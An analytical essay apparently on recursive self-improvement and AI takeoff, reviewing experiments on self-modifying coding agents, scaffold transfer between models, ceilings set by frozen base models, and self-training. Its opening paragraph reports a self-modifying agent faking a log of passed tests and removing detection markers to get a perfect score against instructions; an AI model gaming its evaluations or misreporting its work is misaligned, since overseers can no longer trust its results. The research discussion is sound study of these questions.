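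A self-modifying agent may also learn to cheat on the tests that score it. Sakana AI reports that a DGM agent sometimes produced a false log showing that it had run and passed its tests, and later treated the log as true. The developers then rewarded the DGM for reducing this behaviour. In some cases it got a perfect score without solving the problem, by removing the markers that their detection code relied on, although they had told it not to. A false log wouldn't by itself raise a SWE-bench score, because hidden tests decide whether a solution works. But the episode shows that the loop selects for whatever raises the score, and that people had to read the code to find out what had happened.

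In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified and declared that the benchmark was no longer useful as a measure of coding ability. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), the auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

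These flaws distort the scores more than the gains. The starting and final agents usually share a base model, so both can draw on whatever it memorized in training, although a better scaffold might make more use of it. Faulty tests matter most near the top of the scale. If the tests for about a sixth of the problems reject correct answers, an agent scoring in the high seventies, like the MGM's, may have little room left to improve, and the benchmark could be the reason for a flat curve there. This limit can't explain why SICA slowed down between 38% and 53%.

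### What the curves imply for r

One can roughly estimate r, the feedback exponent in the growth equation, by treating the odds of success as capability and each round of self-modification as a unit of time. If r were 1, each round would multiply the odds by the same factor, and if r were 0, each round would add the same amount. If r were below 0, each gain would make the next one harder to get.

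SICA's best odds rose by 0.41 in its first five iterations, 0.27 in the next five and 0.24 in the last five. In the ELITE run that began with a large jump, the first accepted update added 2.95 to the odds, and the next four added an average of about 0.5 each. Both patterns suggest an r somewhat below 0. The run with Claude Opus 5.5 added 0.2 at the first accepted update, about 0.6 at each of the next two and 0.3 at each of the last three. That is closer to a straight line, which corresponds to an r of about 0. In none of the three runs is r near 1. The uncertainty is large because there are so few tasks, and a different unit of capability would give different numbers. But r would be above 1 only if the unit made the last few points gained on these curves worth far more than the first twenty.

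Self-improvement can have an effect even when r is low. The curves combine two processes. Improved agents are better at editing, but the easy improvements get used up. When the starting agent made every edit in the DGM experiment, only the second process was at work, and progress soon levelled off. Letting improved agents do the editing raised the final score by 10 or 11 points. The feedback therefore helped, but not enough to offset the growing difficulty. In Yudkowsky's reactor analogy, this looks like a k between 0 and 1.

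Faster rounds alone wouldn't change that. ELITE attempted about 16 self-modifications per hour, compared with 0.6 for the DGM, and ended with about the same score on SWE-bench Pro. This kind of speedup raises c, the constant that sets the pace, but doesn't change r.

All of these estimates are for scaffolds around a fixed base model, and they infer r from the slope of a score. A more direct measurement would take agents from early, middle and late in a run, give each the same agent to improve and the same budget, and compare the results. For r to reach 1, the late agents would have to be better editors by enough to make up for the easy improvements being gone. The hyperagents' success at grading mathematics suggests that later agents can be better editors, but it doesn't show that they are better by that much.

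## Do improvements found with one model work with another?

The agents in these experiments improved the scaffold around a base model that did not change during the run. AI companies, however, replace their models every few months, and their rivals use different ones. A company loses a scaffold improvement at the next upgrade if it only works with the old model, and competitors with different models cannot use it. If the improvement works with many models, the company can keep it and competitors can copy it.

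Experiments on cross-model transfer therefore test Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement about trade between AIs fairly directly, although only for scaffolds.

### Swapping the model

In a transfer test, researchers freeze the discovered scaffold, put a different base model inside it, and run the combination on a benchmark. They also run the starting scaffold with the same new model. The difference between the two scores is the scaffold's gain with the new model, which they can compare with its original gain:

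share kept = gain with the new model / gain with the original model

Without the starting agent's score with the new model, nobody can tell how much of a good result comes from that model. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's best-known transfer result lacks that score. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) ran their system on all of SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5 mini and raised its score from 53.2% to 61.4%. They then tested the final agent on SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, excluding tasks that appear in both. With GPT-5 mini, the starting agent solved 34.8% of these unseen tasks and the final agent solved 40.1%. With GPT-5, the final agent solved 48.8%, slightly more than the 48.3% solved by the best officially checked human-designed agent, which used Claude 4 Sonnet.

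Wang and colleagues conclude that their agent's design transfers robustly to other models, but they don't give the starting agent's score with GPT-5. GPT-5 is a stronger model than GPT-5 mini, so the starting agent might have improved just as much with the switch. The result shows that a better model can still do well with the new scaffold, but it doesn't show how much of the original improvement remains.

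*MoHA* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions about long videos, describes a more complete test. It adapts a scaffold to each of several models, freezes the scaffolds, and runs each one with every model. If all the scaffolds work about equally well with every model, the separate searches have probably found the same generally useful design. If each scaffold works best with the model it was adapted to, the gains depend on that pairing. Most of the experiments below cover only a small share of these combinations.

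### The Darwin Gödel Machine with other models

Zhang and colleagues tested the best agent from each of their two main DGM runs. The SWE-bench agent had developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote the edits in the Polyglot run, but o3-mini did the benchmark tasks, so the search selected scaffolds that worked well with o3-mini.

| Benchmark | Model in the test | Starting agent | Final agent | Points gained | Share kept |
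|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 | |
| SWE-bench Verified | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 | 33% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 | 135% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (original) | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 | |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 | 8% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 | 7% |

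For o3-mini on SWE-bench, for example, the share kept is (33.0 − 23.0) / (50.0 − 20.0), or one third. This figure is rough because the test used only 200 tasks. The 10-point gain has a standard error of up to about 4.5 points, so the true share could easily be under a fifth or about a half.

The share for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is above 100% because the new scaffold helped it more than it helped the original model. The newer model scored no better than its predecessor in the starting scaffold (19.0% against 20.0%), but 9.5 points higher in the final one. The starting agent's crude tools had apparently kept the newer model from outperforming the older one. Many other competent scaffolds would presumably have let it do so too, so its large gain was due as much to the poor starting scaffold as to the quality of the final one.

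On Polyglot, almost none of the improvement carried over. The gains were just over one point, which is well within the noise on a benchmark of a couple of hundred tasks. With its original scaffold, the agent scored 32.0% using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, slightly more than it reached using o3-mini after 80 rounds of self-modification. The Polyglot run probably fixed problems that o3-mini had with the simple tools and the Claude models didn't, so the new scaffold had very little to add for the Claude models.

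Zhang and colleagues nevertheless cite the Polyglot scores as evidence that the DGM's improvements generalize across models, and Sakana AI calls the improvements "fundamental and broadly transferable". The SWE-bench results give that claim some support, but the Polyglot results count against it.

### More recent models

Later experiments are just as mixed. The most favourable is *MemoHarness* (2026), which took a scaffold found with OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and ran it, unchanged, with six other models on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. All six improved, by an average of 9.8 points, which is about 117% of GPT-5.3-Codex's own gain of 8.4 points. But the scores are consistent with a test set of only 18 tasks, the number that the paper gives for its cost analysis. If so, GPT-5.3-Codex's gain amounts to one and a half tasks, averaged over repeated runs. The 117% therefore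 means very little, although the improvement in all six models is decent evidence that something carried over.

*SkillOpt* (2026) optimizes a skill, a set of written instructions that an agent reads before starting a task. The skill helped in all four tests with a new model. On one mathematics benchmark, a small model did better with a skill optimized for another model than with one optimized for it.

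In *AutoSaddler* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 improved scaffolds for an assistant agent, and the researchers then ran them with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model from the same company. Haiku scored 30.0% with the ordinary scaffold and 35.6% with AutoSaddler's. Scaffolds from two rival methods, GEPA and Meta-Harness, brought it to only 31.4% and 30.2%, which is hard to distinguish from no gain. The models were the same in each case, so whether an improvement transfers must depend partly on how the search found it. (As usual, the researchers were comparing rival methods with their own.)

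The least favourable result comes from *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), in which one agent, the optimizer, edits the scaffold of another, the executor. When the researchers changed the executor's base model, scaffolds tuned to the old model mostly stopped helping. This finding deserves some extra weight because the scaffolds that stopped helping included some from their own method.

*MoMHa* (2026) compared its scaffold with those from other optimization methods on twelve models, and its scaffold scored highest on eight. Developers had trained the other four to reason at length before answering. Such models may already do some of what a scaffold would make them do. But the study's score also falls as a model produces more text, and these models produce a lot of text with any scaffold, so the scoring method may explain the result.

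The results are plausibly mixed because some scaffold changes repair a defect that would hinder almost any model, such as an editor that can only overwrite whole files, while others compensate for one model's habits and lose their value with a model that has different habits. The same edit can do both, so reading the code isn't enough to predict whether it will transfer. The DGM's Polyglot agent presumably had some generally sensible improvements, but the new models already did well enough without them.

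### From one set of tasks to another

An improvement can also fail to carry over because it suits the tasks that guided the search. The agent that the DGM developed on SWE-bench still improved the Polyglot score, by 89% as much as a run on Polyglot itself did. That test seems to have changed the model as well as the benchmark, since the starting score of 14.2% is o3-mini's. The agent developed on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%, which is 15% of the gain from a run on SWE-bench.

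The difference may come from the tasks. SWE-bench involves much more editing of existing code than Polyglot does, so a search on it selects more strongly for better editing tools, which are useful nearly everywhere.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the DGM on Polyglot's Python tasks alone. The resulting agent was slightly better at Python than an agent from the full run and worse at other languages, but it still did far better in those languages than the starting agent. Scaffolds from *VERSE* likewise kept their advantage when moved from Python to newer tasks in Go, Java, Rust and TypeScript.

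Improvements carried over less well when the task changed more. Wang, Ge and colleagues took ten scaffolds that had developed while repairing software projects and ran them on Terminal-Bench without further changes. All ten scored below the unmodified starting scaffold's 37.1%, by about 5 points on average, and the worst scored 27.0%. Moving ten scaffolds the other way, from Terminal-Bench to software repair, had less effect. Six beat the starting scaffold, three did worse and one tied.

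*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) describes a search that produced a scaffold for sorting pieces of text into categories with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The scaffold chose between prompts using fixed thresholds that anyone could read and copy, such as whether there were at least 30 categories and whether their names averaged more than 40 characters. When the model made a single attempt, the scaffold did slightly better than the original on two of three new sets of categories. That advantage reversed when the model made two attempts and a task counted as solved if either succeeded. At 64 attempts, the scaffold was between 6 and 11 points worse than the original on all three sets.

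*Harmony Harness* (2026) found similar losses, and a way to avoid them, on two secure-coding benchmarks, BaxBench and SecRepoBench. Scaffolds that Meta-Harness developed on one benchmark scored lower on the other than the starting scaffold did, with 39.3 against 42.9 on BaxBench and 36.7 against 46.7 on SecRepoBench. Harmony Harness stores general changes separately from those that suit one benchmark, and loads only the general ones on a new benchmark. Its transferred scaffolds raised the starting score from 42.9 to 57.1 on BaxBench and from 46.7 to 70.0 on SecRepoBench. A scaffold developed on SecRepoBench itself reached 76.7, so the scaffold transferred from BaxBench achieved 78% of that improvement.

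This fits Hanson's emphasis on modular content rather well, since improvements here transfer better between models when a developer keeps them in separable modules. But the modularity was a design choice, and a developer who only cares about one set of tasks has less reason to make it.

### Moving the improver instead of the improvement

A hyperagent's procedure for making improvements may be more portable than any particular scaffold. Zhang and colleagues moved hyperagents from other tasks to grading mathematics. They kept the improver fixed, gave it 50 attempts, and measured how much its best agent improved on the starting agent, on a scale where 1 is perfect grading.

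| What moved to the new task | Median gain after 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.000 |
| Only the part that does tasks | 0.100 |
| Only the part that makes improvements | 0.620 |
| Both parts | 0.630 |

The size of the improver's gain is hard to interpret because the starting agent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format. Part of the 0.62 comes from learning to submit a grade in the right format. Fixing the format wasn't difficult, but the unimproved improver usually failed to do it in 50 attempts, so the two improvers do differ in skill.

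The advantage also shrank with time. When Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents continue to modify themselves for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, but the difference was not statistically significant. On this evidence, a transferred improver gives a head start but doesn't necessarily lead to better final performance. The experiment moved improvers to a new kind of task, so it doesn't show whether they would work as well with a new base model.

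*VERSE* gives partial support from a different system. Its optimizers can rewrite their own prompts, tools and notes. Wang, Ge and colleagues moved some optimizers that had done so from software repair to Terminal-Bench. After two more rounds of improving the executor there, the scaffolds these optimizers produced scored between 37.8% and 41.2%, compared with 33.0% to 37.1% for optimizers that had never changed their own procedure. Rewritten optimizers moved in the opposite direction had no advantage. So the skill of improving scaffolds sometimes remained useful on new tasks, even though the executor's scaffold could be useless there.

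Whether the search procedure works with other models may matter more for takeoff than whether the scaffold it finds does. A company whose scaffold stops working with a new model can search for another, and ELITE's search cost about $8. If the procedure works with most models, losing the scaffold is a minor setback for the company. But a rival with the procedure can also build an equivalent scaffold without seeing the original.

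### Models and scaffolds that develop together

All these scaffolds developed around frozen models. A developer that controls the weights can also alternate between training the model to work with its scaffold and adjusting the scaffold to the newly trained model. *CoTrace* (2026) does this, then separates the model from the scaffold.

In the original scaffold, the base model solved an average of 18.7 of the 89 tasks on Terminal-Bench. A version further trained on worked examples solved 18.3, and a version that also learned by trial and error solved about one more task than the base model. Much of the gain from training inside the loop therefore disappeared when the models ran without their matching scaffold.

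The researchers also tested each version on SWE-bench Lite in mini-swe-agent, a simple third-party scaffold. The version trained on worked examples solved 24.7% of the tasks in mini-swe-agent and 35.0% in its own scaffold. It ended 155 tasks without submitting a code change in mini-swe-agent, compared with 64 in its own scaffold, so it had apparently come to depend on its own scaffold even for submitting an answer.

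This is closer to the situation Yudkowsky described in 2008, in which an AI's parts work with each other but not with the parts of other AIs. A rival who copied the scaffold would still lack the model's weights, which the developer may never release. If more developers train models and scaffolds together, scaffold improvements could become less portable than they were in the DGM experiments. Results from frozen models would then be a poor guide to the systems that matter most.

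### Who benefits from an improvement that transfers?

The case for a distributed takeoff starts from the fact that a scaffold is text. Each improvement is a Python tool or an English instruction that each model interprets, which avoids the language barrier Yudkowsky expected between AIs. *MemoHarness* could therefore move a scaffold from an OpenAI model to models from Anthropic and Google without translating anything. Ordinary programming languages and English serve as the common standards that Hanson predicted.

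Copying an improvement also takes much less time than finding it. Zhang and colleagues needed about two weeks for the DGM's SWE-bench run, but anyone with its final code could use the result the same day. They and several of the other teams have published their code, and rival researchers have since run the DGM and HGM search methods with models that didn't exist when the DGM appeared. Hanson's picture of a community that builds on shared content describes this part of AI research well.

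Yudkowsky's exception for similar AIs may apply here, though, since today's language models have broadly similar designs and learn from much of the same human writing. Transfer between them is weak evidence that improvements would also work in an AI with a very different design, and nobody has been able to test whether they would.

Transfer also helps a single owner, which is a more serious problem for the distributed reading. If one company had kept the DGM's SWE-bench agent secret, it would have carried the scaffold over when it replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and gained 40.5 points over the starting agent without further search. A local takeoff needs improvements to accumulate like this from one model to the next. If scaffolds never transferred, a leading company would have to rebuild them after every upgrade, which would slow it down as well as its rivals.

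Secrecy can also keep improvements from spreading between developers, as Yudkowsky expected incompatibility to do. A company can run a scaffold on its own servers and show customers only the results, so a rival may have no code to copy even though the code would work for it. Transfer experiments measure whether an improvement would help someone who had it, so they provide no evidence about how many people will get it.

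How much secrecy matters depends on what rivals can already get. The HGM's agent solved 40.1% of the unseen SWE-bench Lite tasks with GPT-5 mini. Wang, Piękos and colleagues also tested SWE-agent, a publicly available scaffold built by people, with the same model. It solved 39.6%, so keeping the HGM's agent secret would have protected a lead of half a percentage point.

The transfer results therefore weaken one of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting improvements to stay local, but they don't show that improvements will spread. They would favour a local takeoff more clearly if improvements transferred well between one company's successive models and poorly between companies. The DGM's SWE-bench results fit this pattern, with a share of 135% for another Claude model and 33% for a model from OpenAI. But *MemoHarness* found the opposite with its OpenAI scaffold, which gave its smallest gain, 3.8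 points, to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its largest, 23.3 points, to GLM-5, from a Chinese company. With so few tests and such different models, there is no sign yet that improvements consistently transfer better within a company.

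## How much of the gain depends on a base model trained elsewhere?

Anyone who uses a scaffold needs a base model to run it with, whether they found the scaffold or copied it. The DGM, SICA, the HGM, the MGM and ELITE all used models that other organisations had trained. Hanson expected any AI to inherit much of its ability from the wider economy, while Yudkowsky expected outside help to matter less as an AI got better at improving itself. Comparing these views requires separating what a self-improvement loop changes from what its builders gave it.

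### What the "self" is

All these loops change only the scaffold. The DGM's designers chose not to let it train models because training takes a lot of computing power and would have added complexity.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on the Polyglot coding benchmark, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited the agent's code and OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the exercises. Neither model changed, so only the code they both used improved.

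Using one model to solve the tasks and another to edit the scaffold also weakens the feedback. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher coding score will be better at modifying itself. In the Polyglot run, however, the score measured how well o3-mini worked with the scaffold, while the quality of the next edit depended on how well Claude worked with it. A change that only corrected a recurring o3-mini error would raise the score without making Claude a better editor. Some changes must have helped both, since the full DGM beat the version with a fixed editor by 10 points.

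Whether to call this recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. A forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, distinguishes an "easy" kind, in which AIs replace human researchers and build better AIs, from a "hard" kind, in which an AI redesigns itself and keeps its memories and goals. The DGM fits neither description well. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found that some people use the term for any feedback in which a model's capabilities help produce better models, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential or fully autonomous growth. The DGM does not meet even the loosest definition, because no model gets better. METR avoids the term and asks how strong the feedback is, which is the more useful question here too.

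### The same loop with a weaker model

An early experiment shows how much the answer can depend on the base model. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program called an improver. It takes another program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the version with the highest score. Since the improver is itself a program, it can take its own code as input:

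I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

Here I_t is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, and û is the improver's score, the average quality of its solutions to a set of ordinary tasks. L stays the same throughout.

In the main task, the solution program had to predict the correct labels of new ten-bit strings from labeled examples, some of which were wrong. A hidden rule set the correct label by whether certain positions contained an odd or even number of ones. With GPT-4 as the language model, the average score over five runs rose during the first three rounds of self-improvement. One of the resulting improvers also beat the original on five tasks not used in its development. On one of these, a logic problem called 3-SAT, its solutions scored 75.1% and the original's scored 21.2%.

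With GPT-3.5, the same loop lowered the average score. Only three of the 25 runs (12%) gained at least 3%. Scores also fell with Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, but more slowly, partly because many of its edits were harmless changes to documentation and prompts.

GPT-3.5 had started ahead, scoring 65% with the original improver to GPT-4's 61%. Zelikman and colleagues attribute this mainly to GPT-4 writing more ambitious solutions that ran out of time. GPT-3.5 had reasonable ideas for improving the improver, such as genetic algorithms, but often implemented them badly. Some of its edits did little damage to short solutions but ruined the improver's longer code. Others produced improvers that returned every program unchanged, which ended further progress.

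The strength of the feedback therefore depends on the base model as well as the loop. The same few lines of code led to improvement with one model and decline with two others. This evidence comes from three old models on one main task, and the researchers did not think their best scaffolds were better than those experts build by hand.

Later work supports the same conclusion, but less directly. Robeyns and colleagues report that much smaller models can run SICA and solve many of its benchmark tasks, but that improving SICA requires powerful ones. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) describe an experiment by Xue and Yang in which a model designs its own improvement process as it goes along. This approach outperformed two kinds of human-designed process with a strong model but did worse than them with a medium one.

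Liu and colleagues warn that a model that is better at coding but weaker at general reasoning could produce less self-improvement in the MGM, which depends on working out why an agent failed. The two ELITE runs, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 5.5, can't isolate the effect of the model because they also started from different scaffolds. A clean test would run the same loop from the same starting scaffold with several current models, then run all the resulting agents on a single fixed model.

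### A new scaffold or a new model?

The transfer tests in the previous section also make it possible to compare the gain from rewriting a scaffold with the gain from replacing the model. The first two rows below come from the DGM and the third from the MGM:

| Benchmark and change of model | Original model, starting scaffold | Original model, rewritten scaffold | Replacement model, starting scaffold | Replacement model, rewritten scaffold |
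|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.2% | 30.7% | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks), Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.3% | 78.3% | 45.0% | 75.0% |

On Polyglot, 80 rounds of self-modification gained 16.5 points, while running the original scaffold with Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 21.4. Running it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that wrote the edits, would have gained 17.8. But on SWE-bench, rewriting the scaffold gained 30 points and replacing the model lost one point, which is well within the noise.

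Changing both the scaffold and the model gained 39.5 points on SWE-bench and 22.6 on Polyglot. One way to divide the credit is to make the changes in each order and average the results. On SWE-bench, changing the scaffold adds 30.0 points if done first and 40.5 if done second, for an average of 35.3, or 89% of the total. On Polyglot, it adds 16.5 points if done first and 1.2 if done second, for an average of 8.9, or 39%. The two changes reinforced each other on SWE-bench, while their gains largely overlapped on Polyglot.

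In the MGM experiment, the replacement model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 23.3 points lower than the original in the starting scaffold. Liu and colleagues treat it as the stronger model, so the scaffold probably suited it badly. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash also scored only 50.0% there, but it scored 64.0% on SWE-bench Verified in the scaffold that Ren and colleagues started from. The two teams may have used different tasks, but the 14-point gap suggests that the choice of "simple scaffold" in such comparisons can substantially change a model's score.

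A rewritten scaffold can sometimes make up for a much smaller model. With the MGM's Polyglot scaffold, Qwen scored higher than GPT-5 did on a public leaderboard, even though GPT-5 has, by an outside estimate, about 117 times as many parameters. The leaderboard result presumably came from a different scaffold, which may explain part of the difference. Qwen is also a newer model than GPT-5, and recent small models owe much of their ability to better training.

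The percentages above depend heavily on the choice of starting point. The DGM's first agent was deliberately crude, which makes the scaffold's contribution look larger, and so does using SWE-bench scores from tasks that guided the search. The Polyglot comparison replaces a small reasoning model from one company with a general model of about the same age from another, so it measures the difference between two kinds of model, not progress over time. Some models may also have seen more of a benchmark during training than others. Zhang and colleagues think SWE-bench is more likely than Polyglot to have been in the training data.

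The two gains also differ in cost. Model use for the DGM's SWE-bench run cost a substantial amount. Replacing the model took a user almost no effort, but only because its developer had already spent far more on training it. That training also improved performance on many other tasks, so cost per point isn't a fair way to compare the two gains.

These figures compare one trained model with another, so they don't measure the base model's total contribution to an agent's ability. Every score in the table would be zero without a language model.

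Comparing experiments from different dates gives a rough idea of how much outside progress contributed. The DGM's best agent finished at 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified. In 2026, the agents at the start of the ELITE and MGM experiments scored 64.0% and 68.3% before making any changes to themselves. Their scaffolds and test tasks probably differed from the DGM's too, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the models. Still, waiting for the next generation of models and basic scaffolds would have led to a higher score than keeping the DGM's final agent and its original model.

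### Is there a ceiling?

If a loop can't change its base model, it seems that it must eventually run out of improvements. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give a formal version of this argument. Suppose that quality is a number between 0 and 1, and that round t of revision adds η_t to it. All the gains together can't exceed the room that was left at the start:

η_1 + η_2 + η_3 + … ≤ 1 − V_0

Here V_0 is the starting quality. The gains must therefore shrink towards zero. For example, if an agent starts at 20% and can never exceed 60%, at most 40 rounds can add a full point each.

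To apply this to a frozen model, they assume that its weights, W, set a maximum quality, V*(W), that no scaffold the model can build will exceed, so only a change to the model can take the system past it. They also assume that a better scaffold can enlarge the set of changes an agent can make with the same weights. In their example, an agent writes a script for running tests in isolation, which lets it check, and so keep, repairs it previously couldn't verify. They compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop, where better tools extend what the hands can do but rearranging the workshop doesn't make the hands more dexterous.

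On these assumptions, a growing scaffold can delay the slowdown but not prevent it. Even the delay isn't certain, because each addition to the scaffold could help less than the last. With a frozen model, progress must therefore reach a ceiling eventually, but it could be fast until then.

The mathematics is sound but elementary, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge. The conclusion depends almost entirely on assumptions that they state openly but do not prove. Any score with a maximum of 100% has a ceiling, however the weights change. For takeoff, the important quantity is V*(W) on real work that has no maximum score, and the argument provides no way to calculate it. A ceiling well above the level of the best human engineers would do little to rule out foom.

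The ceiling argument also has a loophole, because a scaffold is a program and a program can train a model. Zhang and colleagues point out that Python can in principle express any computation, and they hope that future agents will rewrite their own training scripts. If an agent trained a second model and sent it the difficult work, the original weights would still be frozen but would no longer set the limit. The argument therefore holds only if agents are barred from doing this or if W includes the new model.

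There is evidence for only parts of the argument. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had a stronger and a weaker Claude model revise their own repairs to 55 software problems over four rounds. The gains fell towards zero, although the unsolved problems also became fewer and harder. In 401 real programming sessions, the amount of code changed between saved versions also fell steadily. But they found the same decline in 9,395 sessions from before AI coding tools existed, so levelling off doesn't show that a frozen model is the cause.

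Using more copies of the model didn't remove its weaknesses. The 30 agents in the 55-problem experiment differed in model strength, feedback and random variation, but all used models from one family. In every round, there was at least one problem that none of the 30 solved, and a majority failed on 23 of the problems. The agents' instructions differed only slightly, so the result is better evidence about repeated sampling than about what a very different scaffold could do.

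The claim that a growing scaffold delays the ceiling is still untested. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have proposed, but not run, an experiment that would hold the model fixed, add capabilities to the scaffold one at a time, and record the gain per round and the number of tasks the agent solves at least once in many attempts.

Two results from earlier sections bear indirectly on whether the base model sets a ceiling. On Polyglot, the HGM ended at 77.9% and the MGM at 93.2% with the same frozen model and budget. The HGM's score was therefore far below the model's limit, and a plateau in one kind of search is poor evidence of a ceiling. By contrast, the text-sorting scaffold in *Elicitation or Expansion?* helped slightly when the model had one attempt but did worse than the original when it had 64. It seems to have made the model more likely to give answers it could already produce while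 reducing the variety of its answers, and scaffolds of that kind would approach a ceiling without delaying it.

### What goes into a base model

Self-improving programs relied on outside help long before language models. Yudkowsky's main historical example of a self-modifying AI was Eurisko. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* repeats Schmidhuber's 1987 criticism that Eurisko's success depended heavily on its user, Lenat, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand.

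The agent in the MGM experiment rewrote its own scaffold, but it relied on materials from several countries and the work of many people who did not know about it. Its base model came from the Chinese company Alibaba and its processors from Nvidia. The researchers used German computing centres, with public funding from Germany and a Chinese scholarship programme. The benchmark tasks came from open-source projects, whose programmers had written the code, reported the bugs and fixed them.

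The base model itself has a longer supply chain. Developers train language models on text and code that people wrote, mostly for other purposes. They also pay contractors and specialist firms for more training tasks, worked solutions and grading. Training needs large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can design or manufacture, and investors must pay for data centres well before they know what the finished model will earn. It also takes a lot of skilled labour. The GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's technical description of the model, lists hundreds of authors.

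On Hanson's view, the base model's abilities are what he meant by content. The loop adds a little to abilities that an entire economy accumulated, and how well it works depends on how many of them the model has absorbed. STOP's best ideas fit this account. When GPT-4 rewrote the improver, it proposed beam search, genetic algorithms and simulated annealing. It applied some of them in ways that Zelikman and colleagues had not seen before, but all three were standard methods that people had developed decades earlier.

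The way developers train language models supports Hanson's position less well. He had dismissed the idea that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence. Training a language model is fairly close to that, since one general method learns from an enormous quantity of text without anyone organising it into modules. The text is full of human knowledge, so it isn't raw data like camera images or sensor readings, but no one had to build up the content piece by piece, as Lenat tried to do with Cyc.

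Even if a system depends on a base model and other inputs made elsewhere, Yudkowsky's side can still expect a local takeoff, since he always expected people to do most of the early work. If ten companies can all rent the same base model, any lead must come from what each one adds. One company could still pull away because of a small advantage that compounds, even if nearly all of its system's knowledge came from the base model.

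The experiments with frozen models can't test this reply, because they exclude the step it depends on. Their loops have become somewhat less dependent on human design. The DGM used a fixed procedure to diagnose failures, hyperagents can rewrite theirs, and ELITE doesn't use benchmark scores in its search. But in each case the base model came from outside and did not change, so the largest outside contribution could not shrink.

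Developers that own their base models could let a system train its own successor. The system would then no longer need someone else's model, but it would still need chips, electricity and money, and probably new data. Hanson counted firms' need for one another's inputs among the things that keep any one firm from getting far ahead. That need holds back a leader only while suppliers also sell to its rivals or can refuse to sell to it. A company far enough ahead might outbid everyone else for chips.

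## How far can a model improve by training on its own output?

In self-training, the system also modifies its model's weights, which stayed fixed in the coding agents. The model produces some of its own training material, such as worked examples or practice problems. If training makes it better at producing this material, each round could make the next one more effective.

Much of this work uses reinforcement learning (RL). The model makes several attempts at a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded attempts more likely.

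### Writing its own training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write its own fine-tuning data. Their system, SEAL, has an inner loop that tests the data and an outer loop that improves the model's skill at writing it. In the main experiment, with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the inner loop worked like this:

1. The model reads a short factual passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it. This list is the "self-edit".
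2. A training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the passage and the self-edit.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The share it gets right is the self-edit's reward.

The outer loop takes 50 passages, tests five self-edits for each, and keeps the best for each passage. It discards the copies used for testing and fine-tunes the original model on the 50 chosen self-edits, so that the model's later self-edits resemble them. The improvement from round to round is therefore in the model's skill at writing training data, which makes SEAL a fairly direct example of a system improving its own improver.

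| Material used for fine-tuning | Accuracy, one passage at a time | Accuracy, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and statements from the original model | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and statements from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and statements from SEAL after two rounds | 47.0% | 43.8% |

After two rounds of RL, SEAL's data was slightly more useful than data from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. But a better prompt helped even more than the RL had. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the original model to rewrite the passage in a few different ways, instead of listing its implications, accuracy reached 49.4%. Two rounds of RL then raised that to 55.6%.

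Across all five prompts tried, the first round of RL added an average of 5.0 points and the second added 1.9. Two rounds are too few to establish a curve, but the smaller second gain looks more like the scaffold experiments, where performance rose early and quickly flattened, than like acceleration.

In a second experiment, a small Llama model from Meta chose settings for its own fine-tuning on visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark. The options included the learning rate and several ways of generating extra examples. Its choices led to a correct answer 20% of the time before RL and 72.5% afterwards. The test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected to be solvable with good settings, so these aren't ordinary benchmark scores. With settings chosen by people, the model solved all eight.

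SEAL also takes a lot of computation for its size. Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because it requires fine-tuning and testing a whole model. A round of 750 tests took about six hours on two high-end processors. The passages also had to come with questions and reference answers, so SEAL can't yet learn this way from ordinary text. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions.

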